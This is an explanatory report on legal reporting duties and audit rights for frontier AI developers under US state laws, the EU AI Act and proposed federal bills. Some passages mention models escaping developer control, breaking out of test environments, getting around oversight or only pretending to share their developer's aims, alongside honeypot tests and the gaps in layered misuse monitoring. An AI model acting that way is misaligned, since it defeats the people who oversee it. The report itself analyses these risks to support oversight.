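# Reporting obligations and audit rights for deployed frontier AI systems

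## What reporting duties and audit rights are, and which laws contain them

Reporting duties and audit rights are legal tools for overseeing highly capable AI models once people outside the developer are using them. A reporting duty obliges the developer to tell an authority or the public certain things about a model, for example that someone has stolen it. An audit right allows someone other than the developer to inspect the developer's records, systems or models to check how it manages the risks. California and the European Union already have such rules in force. New York and Illinois have enacted rules that apply from 2027, and members of the US Congress have proposed several federal versions.

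The rules cover frontier models, which the US state laws define as general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Their heavier duties apply to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These laws focus on catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a listed kind. The list covers incidents in which a model helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

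### Why release does not settle a model's safety

Developers test a model before they deploy it, or make it available outside the company. Those tests describe the model with the tools and safeguards it had at the time. After deployment, users bring tasks that nobody thought to test. Customers connect the model to email accounts, web browsers or payment systems, so a mistake that would once have produced a wrong paragraph can now delete files or send money. The developer keeps changing the model and the filters around it. Attackers look for wordings that get past the safeguards, and a thief who copies the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can run it without any safeguards.

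The developer holds most of the evidence about these changes. Outside researchers can question the public version of a model and record its answers, but they cannot see how many other users received the same dangerous answer, what the developer's unpublished tests found, or whether anyone at the company had raised the alarm. They also cannot see internal use, which is the work that a developer's own staff do with models, including unreleased ones.

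Reporting duties and audit rights both move some of this evidence out of the company, but they fail in different circumstances. A developer that notices the theft of a model's weights and must report it within days will alert the authority quickly, while an auditor who visits once a year might not hear of it for months. If the developer keeps no proper record of who opens the files and so misses the theft, it has nothing to report, and the authority can't distinguish this case from one where no theft occurred. An auditor who asks for the access records would find that they are missing or inadequate.

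A report depends on the developer noticing an event, classifying it as reportable and being willing to submit it. An audit can reveal that the developer failed to look for such events, broke a promise or made a false statement, but only within the auditor's remit and usually after the fact. Auditors can use past reports to decide what to examine, and those with access to internal logs can check whether the developer left anything out of its reports.

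### Four kinds of checking

In debates about AI, people use "audit" for at least four activities, which an example can help distinguish. A company's frontier AI framework, the document in which a developer states how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, might promise to test every new model for its ability to help with biological weapons.

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. In this example, specialists ask the model questions about such weapons and score its answers. A compliance audit is an outside check of whether the developer did what its framework or the law requires. The auditor would check whether the company ran the test before release and acted on the result as promised. An adequacy assessment is an outside judgement of whether the safeguards are good enough. The assessor would consider whether the test would catch a dangerous model and whether the company's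 filters would stop a determined user. An incident investigation begins after something has gone wrong, such as a user getting help with a weapon, and investigators use logs and records of decisions to find the causes.

The most important distinction to keep in mind when reading the laws is between whether a company complies with its framework and whether that framework is adequate. A company that fails a compliance audit against an ambitious framework can still be safer than one that passes every year by fully following a weak framework.

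### How the rules arose

California's SB 1047, the first serious American attempt at such a law, would have made developers of the largest models hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance. The state legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected mainly that singling out the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones that might be just as dangerous.

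Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* calls the first enforceable US framework for the most advanced AI systems. The act has been in force since 1 January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish a framework and follow it. They must also publish a transparency report on the model's abilities, intended uses and risks whenever they release a new frontier model or substantially modify one. Developers must notify the California Office of Emergency Services of critical safety incidents, the US legal term for events that must be reported to a government body. The act also protects employees who raise concerns.

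SB 53 does not require developers to undergo outside audits. A large developer must disclose how far third-party evaluators took part in assessing a model, but it can comply by truthfully reporting that none did. Brookings describes this approach as deliberate, with disclosure coming first to build evidence for later regulation. The approach is weak because the state receives the developer's own account and, apart from whistleblowers, has little to check it against. Brookings leaves open whether the transparency reports will be informative or boilerplate.

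New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. According to NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026), the state had at first approved an annual audit requirement but dropped it during months of negotiation under heavy industry influence. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final text resembles California's, with a shorter deadline for incident reports and more detailed requirements for the framework.

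The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers of the most capable models must report what the Act calls "serious incidents" to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. A 2026 amendment postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, but did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

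A voluntary Code of Practice sets out the Act's requirements in more detail, and providers that sign it can use it to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its chapter on safety and security, while Meta has declined and must demonstrate compliance by other adequate means. Neither the Act nor the Code requires a yearly compliance audit of the American kind. Under the Act, the regulator can instead demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Under the Code, signatories should also bring in independent external evaluators for new frontier models, unless a model is about as safe as one already assessed. California makes companies post their frameworks publicly, whereas in Europe the full document goes to the AI Office and the public gets at most a summary.

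Illinois then became the first US state to require annual outside audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's opposition to state laws on AI developers, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues) describes as strong. The act largely follows the California and New York laws. Most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to keep a framework and to hire an auditor begin on 1 January 2028.

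Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill. The trade groups NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, arguing that the audit requirement was premature because certified auditors, auditing methods and agreed safety standards did not yet exist. NYU Stern answers that the 2028 start date leaves time to develop all three and that the law will speed up the work, though this forecast may be wrong. NYU Stern's stronger argument is that the bill requires only a compliance audit, so an auditor can check whether a company kept its promises without first settling what makes a model safe.

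The audit checks a company only against its own promises, which limits what it can find. The NYU Stern centre cites wording in published frameworks such as "we may also solicit external expert input", which no developer can break and no auditor can meaningfully check. The centre therefore wants other states to specify what an adequate framework must contain.

### The instruments and their status

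As of early December 2026, no US law in force requires a frontier developer to give an outside auditor access. The closest equivalent is a voluntary White House accord. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the administration has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The table compares the accord with the statutes and the federal proposals. Two of the proposals rely on independent verification organizations (IVOs), which under the FRONTIER Act are government-licensed private assessors.

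| Instrument | Status, early December 2026 | Start date | Main reporting duty | Audit right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | In force | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Serious incidents, to the AI Office | The regulator may demand documents and evaluate models, itself or through experts |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Signatories follow it since August 2025 | Sets deadlines and contents for serious-incident reports | Independent external evaluators for new frontier models, with exceptions |
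| California SB 53 | In force | 1 January 2026 | Critical safety incidents, to the Office of Emergency Services | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted, not yet in force | 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incidents, to the Department of Financial Services | None; negotiators removed it |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted, not yet in force | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | Critical safety incidents, to the state emergency agency and the Attorney General | Annual compliance audit by an independent third party |
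| White House accord | Voluntary | Signed 29 September 2026 | No legal duty | Companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, July version (H.R. 9925) | Proposed | None yet | Critical safety incidents, to a new Under Secretary of Commerce | Annual compliance audit; continuing adequacy assessment by an IVO for the largest developers |
| FRONTIER Act, Rep. Trahan's revision | Proposed | None yet | Keeps reporting among its stated purposes | Assessment by IVOs |
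| MONITOR Act | Proposed | None yet | Developers would need approval before release | Assessment by IVOs |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Most measures 18 months after enactment | Incident reporting | Government evaluators inside the companies |

### The federal bills

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with two more members from each party. They had developed it as part of a larger package, the Great American AI Act, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The House referred the bill to two committees the same day (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). AI legislation was generally moving slowly, and by mid-September none of the eleven AI bills that had cleared committee that summer had reached the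 House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

Under the July version, large developers would undergo an annual compliance audit, much as in Illinois, and the very largest would also have to retain an IVO to assess them continuously. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says the IVO would assess whether the developer has a framework that, if followed properly, is adequate to reduce catastrophic risk. He considers the bill the most promising proposal so far because it leaves the technical standards out of the statute, which lets it adapt as models and safety practices change.

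That flexibility makes the assessors' job difficult. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes the benchmark as enough risk mitigation to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An assessor would have to estimate the value of a general-purpose model's benefits and the probability of a disaster that has never happened, then compare them. The bill requires a yearly official report on the market for IVOs and on their independence from the AI industry, evidently because neither can be taken for granted.

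On 19 November 2026, Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act in a statement carried by Targeted News Service, with the full text to follow. The July version would have barred states from adding new duties on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports, but the revision would leave stronger state laws in place. Obernolte has not formally joined the new bill, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

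Two rival proposals appeared within weeks. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) outlined the SAFE AI Act, also on 19 November, and a discussion draft followed in early December. Jacobs, a California Democrat, argued that companies currently write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Senator Adam Schiff, also a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December in a release carried by Targeted News Service.

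Hashim and colleagues find that all three current bills would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations for advanced AI, and give the government power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The bills differ on what a developer must do before release and who does the checking.

The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. MONITOR would create a licensing system that requires approval before any advanced model is released. Hashim and colleagues see this as putting the administration's current practice into law. Both bills leave the assessment to IVOs. The SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use and before deployment. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended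 actions their models take against third parties. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, could also require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow and to maintain human oversight of AI research.

Hashim and colleagues call the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, which is fair if strength means the reach of government power. The ranking is less clear for someone who wants outsiders to examine deployed models soon. Emergency powers to halt a model would begin almost at once, but most of the act would take effect only after 18 months. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, those parts would start in July 2028, half a year after the Illinois audit duty. Using government evaluators would avoid relying on assessors hired by developers, but the government would have to recruit enough specialists. MONITOR and FRONTIER would instead need enough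 competent and independent IVOs.

The SAFE AI Act is for now the only one of the three bills with a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce their bills in the next Congress.

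## Determining which developers and models are covered

A compliance officer can work out whether these laws apply by checking how much computation went into a model, then how much the company earns or spends, then whether anyone outside the company can use the model. The US state laws use all three tests. The EU has no financial test, and the proposed FRONTIER Act's financial test differs from the states'.

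### Training computation

The laws of California, New York and Illinois all set the threshold at 10^26 operations, according to METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*. Operations are the single additions and multiplications that chips perform during training. California's law is in force, and the other two apply from 2027.

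The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* counts computation from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), reinforcement learning (training that rewards good outputs) or other material modification by the developer toward its threshold. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model it intends to take past the threshold, so it can have duties before the model is finished. The law covers only general-purpose models, so it does not apply to a system built only to forecast the weather, regardless of how much computation was used to train it.

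The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25, but models above it are only presumed to pose "systemic risk". The AI Act places its heavier duties on models in this category, broadly those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how a provider can argue that a model above the threshold does not pose systemic risk, for example by submitting benchmark results. The provider cannot rely on the model's safeguards, because the Commission regards them as a way of managing the risk, not as evidence that there is none. The duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

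A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute or learning that it will. The notice is often due before training begins, because the company has to reserve chips in advance and so can tell that it will cross the threshold.

For a standard language model, the Commission accepts a simple estimate of the total computation:

C ≈ 6ND

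N is the number of parameters (the model's weights) used for each token, and D is the number of training tokens, which are words or parts of words. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more, which gives the factor of six. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, N counts only those.

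| Parameters (N) | Training tokens (D) | Operations (C) | Above 10^25 (EU)? | Above 10^26 (US states)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| 200 billion | 20 trillion | 2.4 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 500 billion | 40 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

The 200-billion-parameter model would cross the US threshold only if its developer used another 7.6 × 10^25 operations on later training, more than three times the original run. The largest model, at 1.2 × 10^26, is slightly above the threshold, but a figure 30% lower would be 8.4 × 10^25, which is under it. The Commission accepts estimates that the provider believes are accurate to within 30%. New York's definition has no such allowance, so a developer this close to 10^26 would be wise to assume that the law applies.

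The formula also leaves out some computation. In the EU, a provider need not count safety tests, failed experiments or the training of a larger model whose outputs it used to train a smaller one (distillation). It must still count the operations used to generate private synthetic data (training examples written by a model), including the examples it discarded.

A developer can instead estimate computation from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the time they ran, their peak speed and the average share of that speed they achieved. Using the Commission's figures for Nvidia's H100 chip, 10^26 operations take about 56 million chip-hours, or 25,000 chips running for three months.

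### Revenue and spending

The states' $500 million revenue test for large developers applies to the combined revenue of a developer and its affiliates in the previous calendar year, so a small laboratory owned by a big technology company qualifies through its parent's revenue.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would classify developers by their revenue and AI development spending over the preceding 36 months. A large developer would have more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending. A very large developer would have more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending.

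Suppose a company has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The company earned $100 million last year, its first year of sales, and has spent $2 billion on AI over three years.

| Financial test | Result | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| State laws | Frontier developer, but not large | Basic transparency report, incident reports, no materially false statements about catastrophic risk |
| July FRONTIER Act, "large" (proposed) | Passes | Also a published framework, an annual compliance audit, registration, and summaries of risk from internal use |
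| July FRONTIER Act, "very large" (proposed) | Does not pass | No continuing assessment by an independent verification organization |
| EU AI Act (in force) | No financial test | All the duties for models with systemic risk |

This company's state transparency report would give the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, but would not have to mention any assessment of catastrophic risk. The civil penalties in California and New York apply only to large developers. Under the July bill, however, an outside auditor would check the company every year.

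The states' test can miss a laboratory that spends investors' money for years before it sells much. The federal test would cover more of these companies, but neither test would cover a company with no revenue, however much it spent.

The federal test would also exclude some companies that the states cover. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the 10^26 training run described above would cost about $110 million. A company earning $600 million a year from other businesses could therefore train a frontier model while spending far less than $1 billion on AI.

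### Deployment and internal use

Under New York's definition, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count, so a company can bring in testers without triggering the duties that come with deployment.

The transparency report is due at deployment, but other duties apply even without deployment. A company that trains a frontier model and keeps it for its own staff is still a frontier developer and must report critical safety incidents. If the company is large, its framework must cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It must also regularly send summaries of its assessments to the state. The July FRONTIER Act has similar rules and would have independent verification organizations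 examine internal use at the largest developers.

In the EU, the duties depend on whether a provider has placed the model on the market. The Commission counts internal use as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. Companies therefore cannot assume that a model they keep in-house is outside the AI Act, as Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*. An unreleased model that decides which customers get a refund would probably be covered.

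It is less clear whether the Act applies to an unreleased model that only helps to build its successor. The Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and the Commission's examples do not include this case. The state laws are clearer because a company becomes a frontier developer by training a model, whether or not it sells anything.

### Modified versions

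New York's act requires a large developer to explain in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough to require a new transparency report. The act does not define how substantial the modification must be. A developer could choose a test that few modifications would meet and so publish fewer reports, but it would have to describe the test publicly and follow it.

The July FRONTIER Act defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a model is deployed that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples are allowing customers to fine-tune the model, releasing its weights and adding a new feature. The definition clearly fits a chatbot that gains control of a web browser, but it fits less well when a model becomes more capable through extra training while the product around it stays the same. The bill would give the new Under Secretary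 of Commerce 180 days to set detailed criteria, which could settle such cases.

In the EU, a provider must assess and reduce systemic risks continuously, from the start of the large initial training run until the model goes out of use. The Commission treats all versions that the same provider develops from that run as one model, even if the provider sells them under new names. The EU's approach therefore does not depend on identifying a substantial modification.

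This avoids arguments about when the duties restart, but it can also give new versions of older models extra time to comply. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) notes that providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. In its published answers to developers' questions, the European Commission accepts that a version released now may still benefit from this grace period if it derives from an older training run. Outsiders may be unable to tell which releases benefit, because this can depend on unpublished training details.

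### Open weights and building on another company's model

A developer that publishes a model's weights has deployed the model under New York's definition, because others can then copy and modify it. The act exempts academic research at accredited universities in the state, but not open-weight models. Under the July FRONTIER Act, releasing the weights of a model already in use could require a new transparency report.

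The EU excuses providers of open-source models from some paperwork unless the model poses systemic risk. Many models described as open would not qualify even without systemic risk, because their licences forbid commercial use or require a separate agreement above a certain number of users.

Most companies that build on someone else's model have no frontier duties of their own. A business that pays for access to a model and puts it in an app has none because it did not train the model. New York's definition also excludes a company that makes small changes to a downloaded frontier model, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations.

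In the EU, a company that modifies another company's model generally becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. For the 500-billion-parameter model above, that threshold is 4 × 10^25 operations. The company must then notify the Commission and take on the duties for models with systemic risk.

If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the Commission instead uses a third of the 10^25 threshold, about 3.3 × 10^24. In this example, the limit is then one-twelfth of what it would be if the original developer had disclosed the figure.

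The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold. Yet a small amount of fine-tuning, normally well below that threshold, can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model. The Commission justifies the one-third rule partly by arguing that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the risk. This reasoning implies that the provider should anticipate smaller modifications, including the removal of safeguards, before it publishes the weights.

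If the original developer clearly excludes the EU market when it distributes a model, another company that then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU becomes the provider.

### Is computation the right test?

The amount of computation used to train a model is only loosely related to how dangerous the model is. Better training methods let a newer model match an older one with fewer operations. Distillation can pass many of a large model's abilities to a smaller one, and the EU's count leaves out the large model's training. A model can also perform better when it has more time to reason about each answer, which adds nothing to the training total. The Commission calls computation "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

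The main argument for a computation threshold is that developers can calculate a model's training computation before training starts. Nobody can test whether a model helps with biological weapons until the model exists, and the results then depend on how skilled and persistent the testers are. With a computation threshold, developers know early whether they need to prepare, and smaller companies can easily establish that they are not covered.

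This is a good reason to use computation to decide who must come forward first, but a weaker reason to ignore a model just below the threshold that tests show is dangerous. Under the EU's rules, the Commission can designate such a model and can change the threshold through secondary legislation. A review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which cites an internal note seen by the news service MLex. The note gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, which are the alternative to computation, so improving them may take longer.

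New York's 10^26 figure is written into the statute. From 2028, the office that administers the act must publish an annual report and can use it to recommend changes to the law.

The July FRONTIER Act would require a review of the thresholds at least every two years, but the Under Secretary could only raise them. Raising them would help if cheaper computation brought many harmless models under the law. The bill also tells the Under Secretary to consider advances in efficiency, but these are a reason to lower the threshold, because they can make it possible to train a dangerous model with less computation. Since the Under Secretary could not lower it, a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations would stay outside the law until Congress changed the law.

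## Monitoring deployed models and filing routine reports

A developer can report only what it notices, and after release it has several sources of information about its model. Usage logs record what people asked and how the model answered, and abuse-detection software searches those logs for signs of misuse. Users complain about problems, and companies that have built products on the model pass on the failures their own customers run into. Outside researchers and the developer's security team also look for weaknesses.

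### How developers notice problems

Automated detection usually works in layers, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). Fast classifiers, programs that label text as acceptable or suspicious, check requests and answers in real time and can block them. Slower, more thorough classifiers then re-examine the flagged conversations. Other software searches the accumulated logs from time to time for failures that the fast checks missed. Staff have to review many of the alerts, so making the filters more sensitive catches more misuse but also gives reviewers more false alarms.

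Automated monitors miss many problems. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. That study covered faults in running the services, so the share could be quite different for misuse or dangerous behaviour. Some harm never looks suspicious in the logs. For example, a fraudster's requests for polite business letters resemble ordinary office work, and only the victims learn what the letters were for.

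The evidence is also scattered, since the developer, the cloud company that hosts the model and the business that built the app may each hold part of it. Sidhu and colleagues compared the published safety frameworks of 11 AI companies and found that six clearly described monitoring their models' outputs. Only Microsoft and Nvidia clearly described a way to trace or observe a model's outputs in other companies' products. The companies may do more than they publish, but Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that outside reviewers have found gaps in developers' own monitoring.

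### Monitoring duties and reporting channels

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice has the most detailed rules on monitoring. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories monitor a model from its release until they withdraw it from the market. They gather information about the model's abilities, tendencies and effects to check whether its risks are still acceptable.

The chapter lists eleven example methods, including user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for finding flaws, privacy-preserving logs, and searches of public forums and known malware. Signatories must take the list into account but need not use every method. But they must monitor their model in any of their own products that use it, and they must generally give independent evaluators free access to the model.

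Signatories must also look for serious incidents in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They must make it easier for users and downstream companies to report incidents to the developer or the authorities by telling them about "direct reporting channels, if available". The phrase "if available" weakens the duty, because a signatory could argue that it need not create a channel where none exists. The chapter's rationale for early record-keeping is that relevant information may be lost or overwritten by the time a company learns of an incident.

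The US state laws do not prescribe a monitoring method. The California State Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which is in force, requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company identifies critical safety incidents. It also requires every frontier developer to publish a way for people to contact the company.

California must also provide a way for the public to report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. The form includes a question about why the event qualifies, which an outsider may struggle to answer without the company's records. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. New York's law has the same arrangement from 2027.

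In other fields, reporting is commonly mandatory for businesses and voluntary for users. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes this arrangement and supports a reporting system open to both AI developers and downstream users. A single complaint about a chatbot is hard to interpret, but many similar ones can reveal a pattern. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) therefore proposes pooling individual reports to learn how deployed systems behave, though researchers still have to work out the methods.

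### What the routine reports contain

The reports in the table are due at a release, on a schedule or after a change, whereas developers file incident reports when something goes wrong.

| Report | Content | Timing | Recipient | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report (state laws) | Basic facts about the model; for large developers, also summaries of risk assessments | At or before release of a new or substantially modified model | The public | In force in California; enacted in New York and Illinois |
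| Framework review (state laws) | Review of the framework, with updates where appropriate | At least once a year | None specified | In force in California; New York from 2027, Illinois from 2028 |
| Framework change (state laws) | The new framework and a justification | Within 30 days of a material change | The public | As above |
| Internal-use summary (state laws) | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | In California and New York, every three months or on another reasonable schedule | The state office responsible | In force in California; enacted in New York and Illinois |
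| Disclosure statement (New York) | Names, addresses, major owners and contacts | Every two years, and after a sale or material change | Department of Financial Services | From 2027 |
| Model Report (EU Code) | Full risk assessment and the case for release | By release, then updates | AI Office | Voluntary |

A large developer's transparency report summarises its risk assessments. The report is due by the time the model is released, so it cannot describe how the public uses a new model. A report on a modified version could describe how the public used the earlier version, but this is not required. In Illinois, the risk summaries must be machine-readable, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. This should make it easier to compare companies.

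The annual framework review produces even less evidence. California requires a large developer to do the review but not to file or publish the result, so outsiders can't tell a careful review that changes nothing from one that never happened. If the company makes a material change, it must publish the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. Illinois has the same yearly review and 30-day rule, as Levi and colleagues explain. Readers can then compare the two versions to see whether the company has weakened a promise, but for up to a month the company may be working under rules that nobody outside has seen.

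The EU Code requires each signatory to review every year whether its framework is adequate for the risks it expects over the next 12 months and whether it has followed the framework. The review must cover any breaches and the reasons for them. A signatory must conduct it sooner if it has grounds to think that the framework's adequacy or its own compliance has seriously declined. Signatories must send the AI Office the unredacted framework and each update within five business days of approving it. They do not have to send the review, although it would reveal more than the framework.

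The summaries of risk from internal use give the states information that the public does not get. California lets the developer choose a different reasonable schedule by notifying the state in writing, while in New York the state office must agree to the change. Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) describes the Illinois duty only as "regular summaries", which go to the state's emergency management agency. None of the three states appears to specify what a summary must contain, so a company could send a page of conclusions without the supporting test results, and the state would have to decide whether to believe them.

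The EU Model Report has the most extensive requirements. It must explain in detail why the company considers the model's risks acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would fail. It must also include all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so the AI Office can judge whether a test measured what the company claims. Finally, it describes the safeguards and their limits, how the company has used the model, and how it plans to develop it over the next six months.

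A signatory must update the Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has seriously undermined its case for the model's safety. The European Commission's examples include new tools, more computing power for each answer, a change in how people use the model, and serious incidents or near misses. If the signatory is changing the model, it must finish updating the report before releasing the change. In other cases it has a "reasonable amount of time". It must send an update on its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model's abilities and behaviour have not changed, a more capable model will follow within a month, or the model is about as safe as one already assessed.

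Developers don't have to state in any of these reports how many people tried to misuse the model or how often its safeguards failed in real use. Suppose that, two months after release, the number of accounts a developer closes because users sought help with cyberattacks rises from 50 to 1,000 a week, and nobody suffers serious harm. California would receive no routine report of this, because the developer has changed neither the model nor the framework and the misuse is not internal. An EU signatory would have to update its Model Report only if the rise cast serious doubt on its case for safety, and it could conclude that the closures show its safeguards are working.

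### Proposals for usage, misuse and impact data

Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) argue in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* that governments should collect and link information on where companies have built models into products, how people use those products, and what effects and incidents follow. For example, if many employers screened job applicants with the same few models, usage data would show that bias in one model could affect applicants across all those employers at once.

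The paper suggests specific figures for governments to request and gives the drawbacks of each. A selection follows.

| Figure | What a government could learn | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Total use of a model | How fast AI is spreading and where to direct research | Coarse; a survey may be enough |
| Use by economic sector | Whether critical sectors depend too heavily on a model | Could reveal market gaps to competitors |
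| Use of tools such as web browsers | How far systems can act on their own | The choice of tools may be a trade secret |
| Declined requests and closed accounts | The scale of misuse and how well safeguards work | Could reward companies for detecting less, and inform attackers |
| Anonymised conversations, shared with consent | How safeguards fail and whether users rely too much on AI | Privacy; people who agree to share may not be typical |

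Figures on declined requests come closest to supplying what current reports lack, but they can mislead on their own. Suppose two developers each report blocking 900 requests for help with weapons. The first received 1,000 such requests and caught 90% of them, so it missed 100. The second received 9,000 and caught 10%, so it missed 8,100. A regulator needs the detection rate as well as the count. A developer could estimate that rate by sending test requests through its own filters or by having staff check a random sample of conversations. Requiring both numbers would also weaken the incentive to detect less, because a company that detected less would report a lower rate.

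Other industries already supply comparable data. Stein and colleagues point to the EU's Digital Services Act, under which online platforms report on their moderation decisions, and to the UK's Office for National Statistics, which receives aggregated data from payment companies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which assesses how much AI developers disclose, has indicators for usage data and statistics on how companies enforce their rules, but it measures voluntary disclosure and cannot require it.

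### A standard report on internal use

The proposals on internal use are more detailed, partly because the law already requires a report but leaves its contents open. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) proposes a single format for California, New York and the EU. The format covers the risk that a model does harm on its own initiative and the risk that an employee misuses, steals or tampers with the model. For both, the company would present evidence on means, motive and opportunity.

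Means are the abilities needed to cause harm and hide it. For a model, the evidence would include how much of the company's programming work it can do. Evidence of motive would come from "honeypot" tests, which give a model a chance to misbehave when apparently unwatched, and from records of actual misbehaviour. Opportunity depends on what the model can access and who is monitoring it. For employees, the company would report, for example, background checks and how many people have each level of access.

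Delaney and colleagues expect the argument that a model is safe because it lacks the means to cause harm to weaken as models improve. The argument that it lacks the opportunity depends on controls that the company has to keep testing. They think motive will matter most in the long run, but it is hard to measure because models sometimes only pretend to share their developer's aims. They therefore want evidence on all three, so that the case for safety still holds if one argument fails.

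A company would decide when to report by working through a few questions:

1. Is the internal system riskier than every model the company has released, for example because it is more capable or has fewer safeguards? If not, only the legal minimum applies.
2. Has something undermined the previous case for its safety? If so, the company sends an update within 14 days.
3. Have three months passed since the last report? If so, it sends a routine one.

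The 14-day rule addresses a weakness of quarterly reports. Anthropic used its model Claude Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026 and announced it on 7 April, six weeks later. A period that short could begin and end between two quarterly reports.

The proposal would also require companies to give the strongest arguments against their own conclusions and explain any missing evidence. They would send regulators details on insider threats in a separate confidential annex. The proposal's test for acceptable risk is more debatable. A company would have to argue that internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond that of publicly available AI and other tools, so if public models became more dangerous, an internal model could pass without becoming safer.

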